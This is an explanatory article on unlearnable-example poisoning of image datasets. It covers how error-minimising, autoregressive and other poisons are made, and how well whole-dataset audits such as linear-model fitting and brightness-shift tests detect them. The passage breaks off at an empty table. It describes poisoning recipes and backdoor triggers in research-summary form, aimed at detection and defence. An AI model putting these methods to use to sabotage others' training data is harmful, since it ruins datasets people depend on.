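# Detecting unlearnable-example poisoning in training datasets, and how far such audits can be trusted

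## What an unlearnable dataset is and what an audit asks

An unlearnable example is an item of training data, usually an image, that someone has altered so that models trained on such items fail on ordinary data. The change is too slight for people to notice, but a network trained on thousands of altered pictures does little better than chance on unaltered ones. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposed the idea as a privacy tool. People could publish altered versions of their photographs, and anyone who scraped them to train a model would gain almost nothing. The same technique can ruin a dataset that somebody else needs, so a recipient might want to audit a dataset before paying for a full training run. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method has since spread to text, audio and three-dimensional point clouds. But most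 of the experiments concern image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list.

### Making the noise

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters θ to shrink a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the predictions stray from the labels. Huang and colleagues' recipe, error-minimising noise, adds something else to adjust, a perturbation δ for each image x with label y:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

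The poisoner looks for noise and a network f that together make the labels as easy as possible to predict, on average over the dataset. Both minimisations lower the same loss. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The poisoner starts from a randomly initialised network, trains it for a few steps on the images with their current noise, then holds the network fixed and adjusts every δ to lower the loss further. The poisoner alternates between training the network and adjusting the noise until the loss on the noisy images falls below a preset threshold. The rationale is that a network learns from its errors, so if the noise has already removed them, the network has nothing left to learn from the picture.

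Error-minimising noise harms performance on clean data as a side effect of making training too easy; its objective does not target that harm. A direct attack would choose the noise that gives the trained network the largest possible loss on clean images. But each candidate noise would require a new training run, and Yu and colleagues call the exact problem intractable for deep networks.

The constraint under the inner minimum sets the perturbation budget ε, the largest change the poisoner may make to any pixel value. This budget is usually 8/255. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, so no value changes by more than 8, about 3% of the range.

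The noise comes in two forms. Class-wise poison adds the same perturbation to every image with a given label, so all frogs carry the same faint pattern. Sample-wise poison gives each image its own perturbation. Class-wise noise is easier to make. It is also easier to undo, because averaging the images of a class recovers it (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022, *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*). The paper also reports results from the original experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A ResNet-18, a common image-recognition network, reached 19.9% accuracy on clean test images after training on the sample-wise poison and 16.4% after training on the class-wise poison. The same kind of network reaches about 95% when trained on clean CIFAR-10.

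### Why the usual validation split misses it

Someone who receives a labelled dataset normally holds out part of it, trains a model on the rest and measures accuracy on the held-out part. This assumes that the held-out part resembles the data the model will be used on later. If the whole dataset is poisoned, the held-out part contains the same kind of noise, and a model that has learned to classify by that noise will easily score high accuracy on it.

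Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, measured the gap between accuracy on poisoned and clean images on CIFAR-10. After training on sample-wise error-minimising noise, the network scored 99.99% on held-out poisoned images and 10.02% on clean ones, about what random guessing would get with ten classes. (The original experiment reported 19.9% on clean images; training set-ups differ between papers, and a model is useless at either accuracy.) With four other poisons, networks scored at least 99.98% on poisoned validation images and between 10% and 16% on clean ones. Zhu and colleagues define a dataset as unlearnable if training on it gives both very low accuracy on clean test data and high accuracy on a poisoned validation set.

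The validation score on poisoned data is higher than the score clean data would give. An engineer might well find 99.99% on CIFAR-10 suspicious, because people in the field know roughly what accuracy a ResNet-18 should reach. Nobody knows that for a newly collected dataset, so a near-perfect validation score looks like good news. Testing the model on clean data from an independent source would expose the problem, but the recipient may not have any, and the test could happen only after the training run that an audit is supposed to avoid.

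### Shortcuts

A network trained on an unlearnable dataset learns faint noise added to the images instead of their content. The leading explanation, from Yu and colleagues (KDD 2022), is that the noise is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the training labels easily but does not carry over to ordinary data. Shortcuts also occur naturally. In their example, a model recognises cows by the grass behind them and fails when the grass is gone. Unlearnable noise has the same effect, but someone adds it deliberately and makes it too faint to see.

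To test this, they fitted a linear model, which only takes weighted sums of pixel values, to the perturbations alone, giving each one the label of its image. The model reached 100% training accuracy on error-minimising noise and at least 91.5% on every other poison they tried. The same kind of model reached 49.9% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so the noise is far simpler than the pictures.

That could be a coincidence, so they also tested the converse by building noise whose only notable property was simplicity. They scattered random points around a different corner of a high-dimensional cube for each class, stretched the points into patches, and scaled the result down until it was hard to see. This required no network or optimisation. *What Makes Your Data Unavailable To Deep Learning?* (2022), an anonymised draft of the same work, reports that the synthetic noise cut a ResNet-18's clean accuracy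 on CIFAR-10 to 13.54%. The noise took under three seconds to make on a CPU, compared with roughly an hour on a GPU for error-minimising noise.

In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested more directly what the trained network uses. They moved each image's noise onto a different image and recorded which label the network gave. A network trained on clean data gave the label of the image the noise came from 9.97% of the time, which is chance level. A network trained on error-minimising noise did so 48.97% of the time. The noise therefore strongly influences the network's predictions but falls well short of fully determining them.

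*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the idea that unlearnable noise must be linearly separable. Autoregressive noise, in which each pixel's noise depends on its neighbours' noise, ruins models as effectively as other kinds do, but a linear model fits it with only 39.58% accuracy, compared with 53.88% for clean images. In a 2022 paper, the same group wrote out by hand the parameters of a three-layer convolutional network that classifies the noise perfectly. The explanation that the noise is easy to learn therefore still holds, but the noise need not be linearly separable, so a detector that tests only for linear separability could miss it.

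Poisoned networks also learn something about the pictures, though how much depends heavily on the poison. The researchers froze each poisoned network and retrained only its last layer on 5,000 clean images. Accuracy reached 69.99% for a poison made by maximising the loss instead of minimising it, but only 39.56% for sample-wise error-minimising noise. An untrained network treated the same way reached 35.97%.

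### The families of poison

Much of the variety in poisons comes from attempts to defeat adversarial training, in which the trainer adds the most harmful small perturbation to each image at every step. Error-minimising noise fails against this method, and Wu and colleagues cite 83.02% test accuracy for adversarial training on that poison. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) added a third layer to the objective, making it min-min-max, so that the noise keeps the loss low even under adversarial perturbation. In *CUDA*, Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023) found that this protection weakened as the perturbation budget for adversarial training grew. Accuracy on the robust poison was 48.16% with a budget of 4/255 and 78.71% with 8/255. They attributed the weakness to the reliance on small additive noise and used blurring instead.

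Autoregressive noise can be generated without a network or the rest of the dataset, so a single contributor could apply it. Most poisons cluster by label, so they do little against contrastive learning, which trains on images without labels. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (He, Zha and Katabi, 2022) presents a poison that works against this kind of training.

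| Poison | Names in papers | How the poisoner alters an image |
|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | EM, Err-min | Adds noise optimised to lower the training loss, usually within 8/255; class-wise or sample-wise |
| Robust error-minimising | REM, RobustEM | Adds noise optimised to keep the loss low under adversarial training |
| Autoregressive | AR | Computes each noise value as a weighted sum of its neighbours; the weights belong to the class, the random starting values to the image |
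| Linearly separable synthetic | LSP | Adds random patchwork noise drawn around a different centre for each class |
| One-pixel shortcut | OPS | Sets a single pixel, at the same place and to the same colour throughout a class, with no 8/255 limit |
| Convolution-based | CUDA | Blurs every image of a class with the same random filter |
| Contrastive | CP | Adds a perturbation designed to spoil contrastive learning |

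### Backdoors, owners and saboteurs

Data poisoning covers more than this. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) sorts the attacks by goal. A targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify one chosen test item. A backdoor makes it misclassify any item that carries a chosen trigger, such as a small coloured square. An indiscriminate attack, or availability poison, lowers accuracy in general, and unlearnable examples belong here. The same family also goes by "delusive attacks" and "generalization attacks", so a search under one name will miss papers. (Machine unlearning, despite the name, is something else: the removal of particular data's influence from a model that has already learned from them.)

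For an auditor, the important contrast is with backdoors, because the symptoms are opposite. A model trained on an unlearnable dataset does badly on clean data, whereas a backdoored model does well, which its maker needs because otherwise nobody would deploy it. A good score on independent test images is therefore evidence against an availability poison but almost worthless as evidence against a backdoor. Visibility is a less reliable way to distinguish the two. Yu and colleagues name imperceptibility as a mark of availability poisons, but the backdoor triggers that Li and colleagues describe range from conspicuous shapes to imperceptible pixel changes.

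Most of the literature treats unlearnable data as a way for owners to protect their data. Yu and colleagues mention a company that collected more than three billion face images without consent to build a commercial recognition system. An owner who publishes only altered images can still train on the originals. In their 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reverse the usual terms, calling the poison a defence and any attempt to learn from the data an attack, whereas Zhu and colleagues call the recipient of the data a victim. Li and colleagues list spoiling data for malicious or anti-competitive ends as an ethical risk.

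The poison works identically in both cases, so a detector can show that the data was altered but not why. The right response may depend on the motive. A saboteur's dataset needs cleaning or replacing, while an owner's protective noise suggests that the recipient never had permission to train on the images.

### Two questions and four error rates

An audit can test whether a dataset is poisoned or identify which items are. A whole-dataset test gives one verdict, which is enough to accept or reject a delivery. A per-sample filter classifies each item, which is necessary for keeping the clean items. Success at one does not imply success at the other. Zhu and colleagues state that their tests assess entire datasets, not individual items, so they count errors by dataset.

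The distinction matters because poison can cover only part of a dataset. In the anonymised draft of Yu and colleagues' work, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a randomly chosen 20% of the images poisoned by error-minimising noise reached 94.1% accuracy, against 93.9% for a network trained on the clean 80% alone. The poisoned images did no harm but added almost nothing, though a buyer would have paid for them. Concentrated poison does more damage. When one class of the ten was poisoned, accuracy on that class fell to 2.4%, while accuracy on the other nine stayed at 94.6%. In a face-recognition test with 10,575 identities, synthetic noise on the photographs of just 50 people left the model's accuracy at 13.6% for those people and above 80% for the rest. An audit that called that dataset clean would be right about more than 99% of the identities but would miss the 50 people it needed to find.

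Claims about how well a filter works depend on which ratio its author reports. In a dataset of 1,000 images, 200 of them poisoned, a filter that flags 100 images, 90 of them poisoned, has a precision of 90% (90/100) but a recall of 45% (90/200).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 110 | 200 |
| Clean | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- The false positive rate is the share of clean images that the filter flags: 10 of 800, or 1.25%.
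- The false negative rate is the share of poisoned images that it passes: 110 of 200, or 55%.
- The false discovery rate is the share of flagged images that are in fact clean: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- The false omission rate is the share of passed images that are in fact poisoned: 110 of 900, or 12.2%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 880 of 1,000, or 88%. A filter that flags nothing would score 80%, and this one scores 88% while missing more than half the poison. For someone who deletes the flagged images and trains on the rest, the more useful measure is the false omission rate, which is the poisoned share of the images that remain. It is 12.2%, down from 20% before filtering.

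The false discovery and false omission rates also depend on how much of the dataset is poisoned. Suppose the same filter, with the same false positive and false negative rates, runs on 1,000 images of which only 20 are poisoned. It catches about 9 of them and also flags about 12 clean images, so the false discovery rate rises from 10% to almost 58%, while accuracy rises to nearly 98%. In practice, the false positive and false negative rates may also change with the poison ratio, because many filters train a model on the suspect data. A false discovery rate or an accuracy figure is therefore nearly impossible to interpret without the poison ratio.

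## What the mathematics shows about detectability

One way to test a dataset with little compute is to fit a linear model to it, which scores each class with a weighted sum. On clean CIFAR-10, such a model correctly classifies only about half of its own training images, while on many poisoned versions it correctly classifies nearly all of them. This contrast would work as a general test only if poison makes a dataset linearly separable, poison has to do this in order to work, and clean datasets are not separable. The first claim has been proved for one kind of noise, but the other two are false.

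### Random class-wise noise

Yu and colleagues had fitted their linear models to the noise alone. Zhu and colleagues proved a result about the poisoned images, which are what a recipient actually holds. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns a very crude class-wise poison. For each of the C classes, the poisoner tosses a fair coin for each of the d pixel values, writes down +ε or −ε accordingly, and adds the resulting vector v to every image of that class. If the dataset has N images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the poisoned version is linearly separable with probability at least

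$$1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18} + e^{-d/32}\right)$$

The classifier constructed in the proof uses the noise vectors as weights, so its score for class k is the inner product of the image with that class's noise (the sum of the products of matching entries). Take an image x with label y, poisoned to x + v_y. Its score for the right class is ⟨v_y, x⟩ + dε², because the square of each of the d noise entries is ε². Its score for a wrong class k is ⟨v_k, x⟩ + ⟨v_k, v_y⟩, which has no fixed term like dε². The inner products in these two scores are sums of terms with random signs, which mostly cancel. Geometrically, the noise vectors are nearly at right angles to one another and to the images.

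McDiarmid's inequality, which bounds the probability that a function of independent random variables is far from its average, makes "nearly" precise. The product of a noise vector with an image reaches dε²/3 in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−dε²/18). The product of two different noise vectors reaches dε²/4 with probability at most exp(−d/32). If neither happens, the right class scores more than 2/3 of dε² and every wrong class scores less than 7/12 of it, so the classifier is correct. Adding these failure probabilities over all images and classes gives the theorem.

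For CIFAR-10, N is 50,000, C is 10, d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, and the usual ε is 8/255. The second exponential is then about e⁻⁹⁶ and can be ignored. In the first, dε² is 3.02, so the term is 2e^(−0.168), or about 1.69. Multiplying this by NC = 500,000 gives roughly 845,000, so the theorem's lower bound on the probability of separability is about −845,000, which guarantees nothing.

For the bound to be positive at the same budget, with the same number of images and classes, d would have to be about 253,000, which corresponds to a colour image of about 291 by 291 pixels. With CIFAR-sized images, the budget would have to be near 73/255, more than a quarter of the brightness range. The larger images in common use don't make the bound positive either, because they tend to come in larger datasets with more classes. For 130,000 images in 100 classes at 224 by 224 pixels, the bound is still about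 minus 6,900.

Yet when Zhu and colleagues built the classifier from the noise vectors and applied it to CIFAR-10 poisoned at 8/255, it classified 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly. The 37 errors mean that this classifier does not fully separate the data, but a trained linear model scored 100.0%. The bound is so loose partly because it allows for every pixel being fully bright. It also adds up the risk of failure image by image, although the images resemble one another and are all compared with the same ten noise vectors. At this scale, the evidence for linear separability comes from the experiment. The theorem mainly explains why separation should get easier as images get larger, because the match between an image and its own noise grows in proportion to d, while the random interference grows only with the square root of d.

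Theorem 4.2 covers patchwork noise, which is constant within each of k regions of the image. The bound is the same except that k replaces d, which makes it far weaker. For 16 regions at 8/255, it is about minus 1.3 million, and a positive bound would need more regions than a CIFAR image has pixels. A linear model nevertheless fits 99.87% of CIFAR-10 poisoned this way.

Neither theorem covers optimised noise, or noise that differs from image to image, so for these cases Zhu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between pairs of perturbations, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. For sample-wise error-minimising noise, the similarity averaged 0.1232 for two images of the same class and 0.0024 for images of different classes, so this noise behaves somewhat like a class-wise pattern with a lot of variation on top. This gives reason to expect separability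 but does not prove it.

They also measured how separability depends on the budget. The figures are the share of CIFAR-10 training images that a linear model classifies correctly.

| Budget | Patchwork noise, 16 regions | Error-minimising, sample-wise | Robust error-minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 46.53% | 46.53% | 46.53% |
| 1/255 | 67.85% | 76.63% | 55.44% |
| 2/255 | 89.06% | 93.15% | 61.29% |
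| 4/255 | 98.32% | 99.87% | 69.03% |
| 6/255 | 99.65% | 99.97% | 74.62% |
| 8/255 | 99.87% | 99.99% | 78.49% |

Changing each pixel value by at most one step out of 255 raises the linear fit for error-minimising noise by 30 points. The robust variant of the noise does not come close to full separability, even at the usual perturbation budget.

Theorem 6.4 in the same paper gives a minimum perturbation for separability, but it doesn't give poisoners a useful budget to stay below on CIFAR-10. The theorem compares a linear model's loss on the clean images, at least μ₁, with its loss on the poisoned images plus a penalty for large weights, at most μ₂. If μ₁ is larger than μ₂, some image must have changed by at least μ₁/(2μ₂(C − 1)). With ten classes (C = 10), that minimum always exceeds 1/18, or about 14/255. Linear models fit several poisons completely at 8/255, so those models must have weights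 too large to meet the theorem's condition.

### Effective poison that no linear model separates

Autoregressive noise is the counterexample because it ruins networks even though a linear model fits it worse than it fits clean images. The noise starts from random values, so its patterns in two images of the same class have almost nothing in common pixel by pixel. Zhu and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.0012 within a class. A linear model assigns one fixed weight to each pixel position, and this noise has no fixed pattern for those weights to match.

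A small convolutional network can separate this noise by class. It slides a small filter across the image, and a filter that subtracts a class's weighted sum of neighbours from each value gives zero everywhere on noise of that class. On other noise, the filter leaves positive and negative remainders. These would cancel when a linear model added them up, but a network with one non-linear step can respond to their size.

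These results all concern the noise alone, which experimenters obtain by subtracting the clean image from the poisoned one. Someone who receives a dataset has no clean images to subtract, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the test on whole poisoned images. Separability fell for several poisons besides the autoregressive one.

| Data | Noise alone (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues) | Whole images (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues) | Whole images (Zhu and colleagues) |
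|---|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 | – | 53.94% | 46.53% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 100% | 100.00% | 99.99% |
| Robust error-minimising | 100% | 77.21% | 78.49% |
| Autoregressive | 39.58% | 53.97% | 46.96% |
| NTGA | 100% | 31.48% | 97.39% |

On autoregressive poison, both groups got a linear fit within half a point of the fit for clean images, so a linear test cannot distinguish these poisoned images from clean ones. In all, four of the eleven poisons Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tried produced images that were not linearly separable.

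The two papers disagree about the last row, NTGA (neural tangent generalization attack), which computes its noise from a mathematical approximation of how very wide networks train. One paper reports NTGA images as the least separable of all, below clean data, and the other reports them as almost fully separable. The papers' results for clean images differ by only seven points, so training settings alone probably do not explain the 66-point gap for NTGA. The groups may have tested different versions of the poison. Neither figure is reliable until the discrepancy is explained.

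Zhu and colleagues call separability a sufficient but not a necessary condition for unlearnable examples, citing the robust variant. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that effective noise may have to be simple in some wider sense than linear. They may well be right, but proving it would require a definition of "simple", and a test based on one class of small models would still miss noise that only a different class learns easily.

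### Clean data that a linear model separates

A linear model has d weights and one constant term for each class, so if a dataset contains no more than d + 1 images, the model has at least as many adjustable numbers per class as there are images. Requiring a score of 1 for an image's own class and 0 for the others gives one equation per image for each class. If the images are in general position, meaning here that none is redundant given the others, these equations have a solution for any labels, even random ones. The dataset is then linearly separable whether or not it is poisoned, so the fit is not evidence of poison.

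The limit is 3,073 training images at CIFAR size and 150,529 for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Some standard benchmarks fall within the second limit. For example, the 100-class ImageNet subset that researchers often use in this field has about 130,000 training images at that size, so it is separable without any poisoning.

Thomas Cover published the general counting result in 1965. For two classes and points in general position in d dimensions, every labelling is linearly separable up to d + 1 points, and exactly half of all labellings are separable at twice that number, which is 6,146 for CIFAR-sized images. Beyond that, the share falls quickly towards zero when d is large. Real labels depend on what is in the picture, so a clean dataset can stay separable well past the size at which random labels usually stop being separable.

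Real datasets can break the assumption of general position. Two identical images with different labels make a perfect fit impossible. Greyscale images stored in three identical colour channels have only a third of their nominal dimensions, which lowers the limit for 224 by 224 images to 50,177. Even when a perfect linear fit exists, a short training run may not reach it, so the score on a small dataset may depend on how long the auditor trains the model.

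Dataset size and image resolution seem to matter even above the limit. Zhu and colleagues report that a linear model fits 46.53% of clean CIFAR-10 and 49.38% of clean TinyImageNet, even though TinyImageNet looks much harder, with 200 classes in its standard form to CIFAR-10's ten. TinyImageNet has only about eight images per dimension, compared with sixteen for CIFAR-10, which gives a linear model more room to memorise.

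Training accuracy reflects both how much regularity the data contain and how much the model can memorise, and an auditor needs to separate the two. Measuring accuracy on held-out images, which the linear model never saw, removes most of the effect of memorisation. A model trained on random labels may fit its training images perfectly but will still score at chance on held-out ones. A linear model trained on 2,000 clean CIFAR images can reach 100% training accuracy, but on new images it is unlikely to exceed the 39% that such a model achieves after training on all 50,000. With class-wise noise, held-out accuracy stays high because the held-out images carry the same noise as the training images.

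Zhu and colleagues built a classifier by hand, taking its weights from the noise rather than fitting them to images, so its 49,963 correct answers were not the result of memorising. Their simple-network detector, however, compares training accuracy with a threshold, which is reasonable for 50,000 small images but risky for a few thousand images or for large ones.

A linear model that scores 99% on held-out ordinary photographs should therefore worry the recipient. The sampling error is small, since the standard error with 1,000 held-out images is at most 1.6 percentage points.

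Held-out accuracy is a safer test than training accuracy, but a high score does not prove poisoning. Some clean datasets are easy for a linear model because each class has its own background or lighting, and these regularities carry over to held-out images just as poisoning noise does. A low score does not prove that the data are clean either, because a linear model trained on a small sample may fail to detect the noise, and it is unlikely to detect autoregressive noise at any sample size.

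### The mutual-information account

If linear separability does not explain unlearnable examples in general, another property might, and it could in principle lead to a better test. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*. Two of them also wrote the detection paper, and they now call the linear explanation incomplete.

In the earlier paper, Zhu and colleagues found some evidence that a network trained on poisoned data acts like a linear model. They blended pairs of images and compared the network's output on each blend with the same blend of its outputs on the two original images. For a linear model, the two are equal. The mean squared difference was 0.0002 for a network trained on class-wise error-minimising noise and 0.0189 for one trained on clean data.

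But a linear model suffers much less from the poison than a deep network does. Zhu, Miao and colleagues trained linear models on error-minimising noise and measured 32.09% accuracy on clean test images, against 39.13% after clean training. A ResNet-18 fell from 94.45% to 24.17%. A linear shortcut alone would not make the ResNet-18, the stronger model, do worse than the linear one.

Their alternative is mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. Let Z be the features that a network computes from a clean image, meaning the numbers that enter its last layer, and Z′ the features it computes from the poisoned version. Then

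$$I(Z,Z') = \int \log\frac{dP_{Z,Z'}}{d(P_Z\times P_{Z'})}\,dP_{Z,Z'}$$

One proposal is that effective poison lowers the mutual information between the features of clean and poisoned images. Mutual information is zero if the two sets of features are independent and grows as they become more closely related. In a linear model the features are the pixels themselves, so a small perturbation cannot change them much. A deep network amplifies small changes from layer to layer, which would explain why depth makes the damage worse.

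Mutual information is hard to estimate for long feature vectors, so the researchers projected the features onto 2,000 random pairs of directions and averaged the one-dimensional estimates. On CIFAR-10, the estimate was 0.7122 for clean data, 0.6747 for harmless random noise, and between 0.4969 and 0.6400 for nine effective poisons. Across poisons, the rank correlation between the drop in information and the drop in accuracy was 0.78, and three other estimators gave broadly similar results. When the researchers modified the error-minimising recipe with an extra term that lowers mutual information, test accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. This is better evidence than the correlation that lower mutual information reduces accuracy, although the extra term may have changed the noise in other ways.

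Their own results under adversarial training are harder to reconcile with the account. Error-minimising noise lowers the mutual information by about the same amount with ordinary training (0.0722) as with adversarial training (0.0731), but accuracy falls by 70 points, to near-total failure, with ordinary training and by only half a point with adversarial training.

The theory behind the proposal is also weaker than it may look. Theorem A.3 states that

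$$R_{\text{clean}} \le R_{\text{poisoned}} - 4I(Z,Z') + 4H(Y) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$$

where each R is an expected error, H(Y) is the entropy of the labels, and the last term measures how far apart the clean and poisoned features lie. The proof assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that poisoning adds further Gaussian noise to them. Even if that holds, the theorem gives only an upper limit on the clean error. Lowering the mutual information raises the limit, but nothing in the inequality forces the error to rise with it. The limit may also be too high to mean anything. With ten equally common classes, 4H(Y) is about 9.2. The averaged estimates are not the quantity in the theorem, but a value near 0.7 would leave the limit above 6, and an error rate cannot exceed 1.

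Computing this quantity requires both the clean and the poisoned versions of the same images, and an auditor who has both does not need a detector.

### General proofs

No test that looks only at a dataset can detect every poison without some assumption about clean data. Imagine images in which every class carries its own faint pattern. A poisoner could have added it, or each class could have come from a different camera with its own fault, and the files could be identical in the two cases. Any verdict is then wrong in one of them. A standard inequality from statistics expresses the same limit. If clean datasets follow a distribution P and poisoned ones a distribution Q, every test satisfies

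$$\text{false positive rate} + \text{false negative rate} \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Here TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. If an honest source could produce the same distribution as the poisoner, the distance is zero and no test does better than random guessing. Any proof of detectability must therefore restrict what clean data can look like. For the linear test, the restriction is that clean data are not separable.

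A poison that works cannot be undetectable to everyone, because a full training run and trustworthy test images will expose the model's failure, although bad labels could cause the same failure. Detection is harder when the test must use little computation, there is no trusted data, and the type of poison is unknown. None of the theorems above settles whether detection is possible in that case.

*Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025), by the same three authors as the detection paper, comes closest to an undetectability result. They add a second, keyed signal to poisoned data so that people who hold the key can recognise it. Their Theorem G.1 states that, for someone without the key, the expected score is the same for watermarked poison and benign data. They checked this by running their detector with the right key and with a random one on two backdoor and two availability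 attacks, including error-minimising noise.

The theorem's guarantee covers only the average score of a detector whose key is chosen independently of the watermark. Two sets of images can have the same average score and still differ in ways that a fitted model would detect, and the theorem does not cover an auditor who ignores the watermark and trains a small network on the data.

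## Experiments that test a whole dataset

No theorem guarantees that a test that takes little compute will catch an unknown poison, so the evidence for such tests is experimental. Most of it comes from Zhu and colleagues, who claim in their abstract that methods based on simple networks "can identify all existing unlearnable examples". They built two whole-dataset tests, each of which trains a network on some or all of the suspect data and flags the dataset as poisoned if a measured accuracy exceeds the detection bound of 70%. Neither test needs clean images or any knowledge of the poison.

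### Fitting a small network

Simple Networks Detection has four steps:

1. Take a linear model, or a two-layer network whose hidden layer has as many units as an image has pixel values.
2. Train it on the whole suspect dataset with the usual classification loss.
3. Measure its accuracy on those same training images.
4. Declare the dataset poisoned if the accuracy is above 70%, and clean otherwise.

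Unlearnable noise makes labels easy to predict, so even a small network should fit a poisoned dataset well, whereas clean photographs should be too complicated for it. The separability theorem supports this only for random class-wise noise. The two-layer network is meant to catch poison that a linear model cannot fit.

Two-layer networks learn the same shortcut as deep ones. When Zhu, Miao and colleagues trained them on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean test images was 56.15% after training on clean images and 32.5% after training on images with error-minimising noise.

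The network can't be much bigger, though. Zhu and colleagues rule out three layers because a three-layer network fits clean training data too well for a threshold to distinguish it from poisoned data.

### Shifting the brightness

The Bias-shifting Noise Test uses a full-sized network and makes the pictures harder to use:

1. Split the suspect dataset at random into a training part and a validation part.
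2. Add the same number, either +0.5 or −0.5, to every pixel value in the training part, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
3. Train a ResNet-18 on the shifted images, without augmentation (random changes such as crops and flips).
4. Measure its accuracy on the validation part, which keeps its original brightness.
5. Declare the dataset poisoned if that accuracy is above 70%.

The shift is about sixteen times the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. A network trained on clean pictures performs poorly when the brightness changes between training and validation, but one trained on poisoned pictures should still perform well because it relies on the noise, which survives the shift.

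Zhu and colleagues checked both parts of this reasoning. They took networks trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 and moved each image's noise onto a picture from a different class. With sample-wise error-minimising noise, the network predicted the noise's original label 99.91% of the time. Wu and colleagues got 48.97% in a similar experiment, so how much the noise dominates seems to depend on the set-up. Zhu and colleagues also showed the networks the noise alone. On autoregressive noise, accuracy was 100% after a uniform shift of 0.5 in either direction but 10.14% after random perturbations of 32/255, a quarter of that size.

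A uniform shift may do so little harm to the noise because autoregressive noise consists of relations between neighbouring pixels, and adding the same number to every pixel leaves their differences unchanged. But it also leaves the edges in an ordinary photograph unchanged, so this can't fully explain why clean accuracy falls. Clipping, which cuts values outside the range back to 0 or 1, may be part of the reason. The researchers remark that a shift of −1 or 1 would turn an image completely black or white, which happens only with clipping, but the algorithm as printed has no such step. If their code does clip, a shift of +0.5 turns everything brighter than mid-grey pure white. Noise spread over the whole image would survive in the darker parts, but the picture would be much harder to recognise without the detail in its brighter parts.

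### Results by poison

The experiments cover 30 poisoned datasets: 18 versions of CIFAR-10, and six each of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. CIFAR-100's pictures are the same size as CIFAR-10's but are divided into 100 classes. The table gives the readings on CIFAR-10 for clean data and ten of the poisons. A reading of 70% or less means the test classifies the data as clean.

| CIFAR-10 version | Linear | Two-layer | Shift of −0.5 | Shift of +0.5 |
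|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 46.53% | 57.33% | 49.08% | 42.12% |
| Random class-wise | 100.0% | 99.13% | 100.0% | 99.84% |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 99.99% | 99.77% | 97.85% | 100.0% |
| Robust error-minimising | 78.49% | 99.41% | 99.10% | 99.40% |
| NTGA | 97.39% | 99.13% | 90.82% | 95.26% |
| Autoregressive | 46.96% | 96.75% | 90.96% | 99.98% |
| Adversarial inducing noise | 53.37% | 98.94% | 86.25% | 75.48% |
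| Transferable unlearnable examples | 100.0% | 78.85% | 99.92% | 99.37% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 99.94% | 99.78% | 98.66% | 85.13% |
| Contrastive | 47.49% | 56.87% | 81.31% | 78.28% |
| Convolution-based | 97.89% | 80.40% | 13.62% | 25.08% |

The two-layer network scores above 95% on 15 of the 18 poisoned versions, including the autoregressive one, which a linear model cannot tell from clean data. It also does well on adversarial inducing noise and robust error-minimising noise, both built to withstand adversarial training.

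On the other two datasets, the two-layer network shows an even wider gap between clean and poisoned data. It reaches 26.52% on clean CIFAR-100 and 83% to 90% on the six poisoned versions, and 7.24% on clean TinyImageNet and 97% to 99% on the poisoned versions. The −0.5 shift separates clean from poisoned data about as well, giving 42.15% on clean CIFAR-100, 30.63% on clean TinyImageNet, and at least 94% on every poisoned version of either. The linear model does worse, reaching only 40.25% on CIFAR-100 with robust error-minimising noise and 37.41% with error-maximising noise, which the poisoner makes by raising the loss instead of lowering it.

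Zhu and colleagues say in their discussion that the two-layer network and the −0.5 shift detect all of the poisons, and they repeat this for the longer list in their appendix. But the appendix contains a counterexample for each test. The two-layer network scores 56.87% on contrastive poison, half a point below its score on clean data, so any bound low enough to flag the poison would also flag clean CIFAR-10. The −0.5 shift misses convolution-based poison, which scores 13.62%. The claim is true only if it means that each poison is caught by at least one of the two tests.

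The researchers mention that convolution-based poison exceeds the usual limits on how far a poisoner may alter an image, which might excuse the failure to detect it. That doesn't excuse missing contrastive poison, which they list among the main unlearnable methods. The noise in contrastive poison targets training without labels, which may be why a small network can't use it to predict labels. But this wouldn't explain why the ResNet-18 in the shifted test reaches 81.31%.

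The 13.62% reading is strange in its own right, as it is 35 points below the reading for clean data. To an auditor who knew what clean CIFAR-10 gives, it would look wrong, but the rule only looks for high accuracy and passes the dataset. A rule that also looked for low accuracy would need a clean reference, and the recipient of a new dataset has none. (Other researchers have since built a detector specifically for convolution-based poison.)

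Counting the individual results gives the number of the 30 poisoned datasets that each test misses at different detection bounds.

| Test | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
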